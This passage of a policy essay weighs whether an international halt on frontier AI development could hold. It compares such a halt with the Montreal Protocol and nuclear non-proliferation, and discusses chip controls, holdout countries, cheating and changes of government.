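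The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fought regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, when it faced the prospect of stricter American rules that its foreign competitors would escape. Anthropic takes a similar position on a pause in AI development, and expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998, a compromise, since no one's reading of the science called for exactly these limits. They also agreed to review the evidence at least every four years. Members could then tighten the cuts for everyone without a new treaty if two-thirds of them agreed and that majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption.

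Stronger evidence came in March 1988, when an international scientific review found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for richer countries.

The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries to join by barring its members from trading CFCs with countries outside it. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country in the UN is now a member.

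| Feature | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A small group of chemical companies | Few developers and even fewer chipmakers |
| Substitutes | Companies expected to sell replacements | Existing models replace only part of what better ones would offer |
| Value of a partial cut | Every tonne avoided reduced the damage | A smaller training run may still cross the danger line |
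| Detecting cheats | Air samples from anywhere in the world | Inspectors, chip records and informants |
| Stakes between rivals | Mostly commercial | Military and economic power |
| Tightening the rules | A majority could bind everyone | Washington and Beijing would hardly accept being outvoted |

AI clearly compares well with CFCs only in the number of producers. Substitutes probably matter most, because they gave DuPont a way to profit from the ban. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas a company like OpenAI has little to sell except AI.

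Detection is the other serious gap. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Someone cheated even on this highly successful treaty, and the evidence took about six years to come out. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but in six years developers could easily train several generations of AI models.

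Governments can still borrow the Montreal Protocol's main idea of agreeing on a modest measure and a procedure for tightening it. They might first agree to report large training runs, then cap them, and lower the cap if tests went badly. Scher and colleagues also include a staged version of their plan. But while the protocol's modest first step protected some ozone, a modest limit on AI might protect nobody if it still allowed dangerous training runs.

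### Could the United States and China bring in everyone else?

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could get nearly all other states to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. They believe the coalition could hold back any remaining developers enough to keep them from posing a threat.

Governments that disagree about the risk could plausibly still act together to restrict new chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control vital parts of the supply chain and depend heavily on the United States for security or trade. If they cooperated, a country outside the coalition would find it very hard to build up frontier computing power.

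Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have about 82% of the computing power installed since 2022. Applying the remaining 18% to Stanford's figure for world capacity gives roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in other countries, enough for at least 30 frontier training runs. Many of these chips probably belong to American cloud companies, which Washington can regulate. But Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch small data centres. The draft agreement would go further and ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

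Nuclear weapons show how far two superpowers can restrain other countries. Washington and Moscow both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and nearly every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It kept its weapons even though the United States and China both voted for sanctions. Superpower pressure greatly limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop the most determined countries.

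A halt on AI could survive a few holdouts if they stayed far behind. The coalition would need to keep them there for as long as the halt lasted, which would get harder as better training methods made each chip more useful. Force would be a dangerous last resort, especially against a nuclear power such as India or Russia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a war to stop a rival's AI among the catastrophes they fear.

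The claim is therefore reasonable for the first few years of a halt but doubtful over decades. It also depends on the hardest step having already been taken, because the coalition Scher and colleagues describe is already "very ASI-concerned" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

### Would a halt survive a change of government?

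The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. It also abandoned the Iran nuclear deal three years after signing it. A twenty-year halt would have to survive five American presidential elections. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving all five. China has no such elections, but its leaders can also change course. They would be reluctant to dismantle an AI programme in return for a promise that the next American president might break.

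The Montreal Protocol survived many changes of government, including Trump's first term. By then companies had closed their CFC plants and invested in substitutes, so hardly anyone stood to gain from going back. An AI halt, by contrast, would leave the chips and models in place, and developers would be waiting for a president who would let them resume.

Legislation would help in the United States, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law. Moving chips into monitored data centres would also help. A new government could still expel the inspectors, but other countries would see it happen and have some time to respond before a new model was finished.

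The rule for ending a halt may matter even more. If the halt expires unless every government renews it, a newly elected sceptical leader can end it by doing nothing. If it continues until every government agrees to lift it, a change of leader does less damage, but sceptical governments are less likely to sign. One compromise is to start with a halt of a few months and let a large majority extend it, just as a large majority of the ozone treaty's members could tighten their cuts. Washington and Beijing would probably both demand a veto, in which case the halt would last only as long as the more sceptical of the two allowed.
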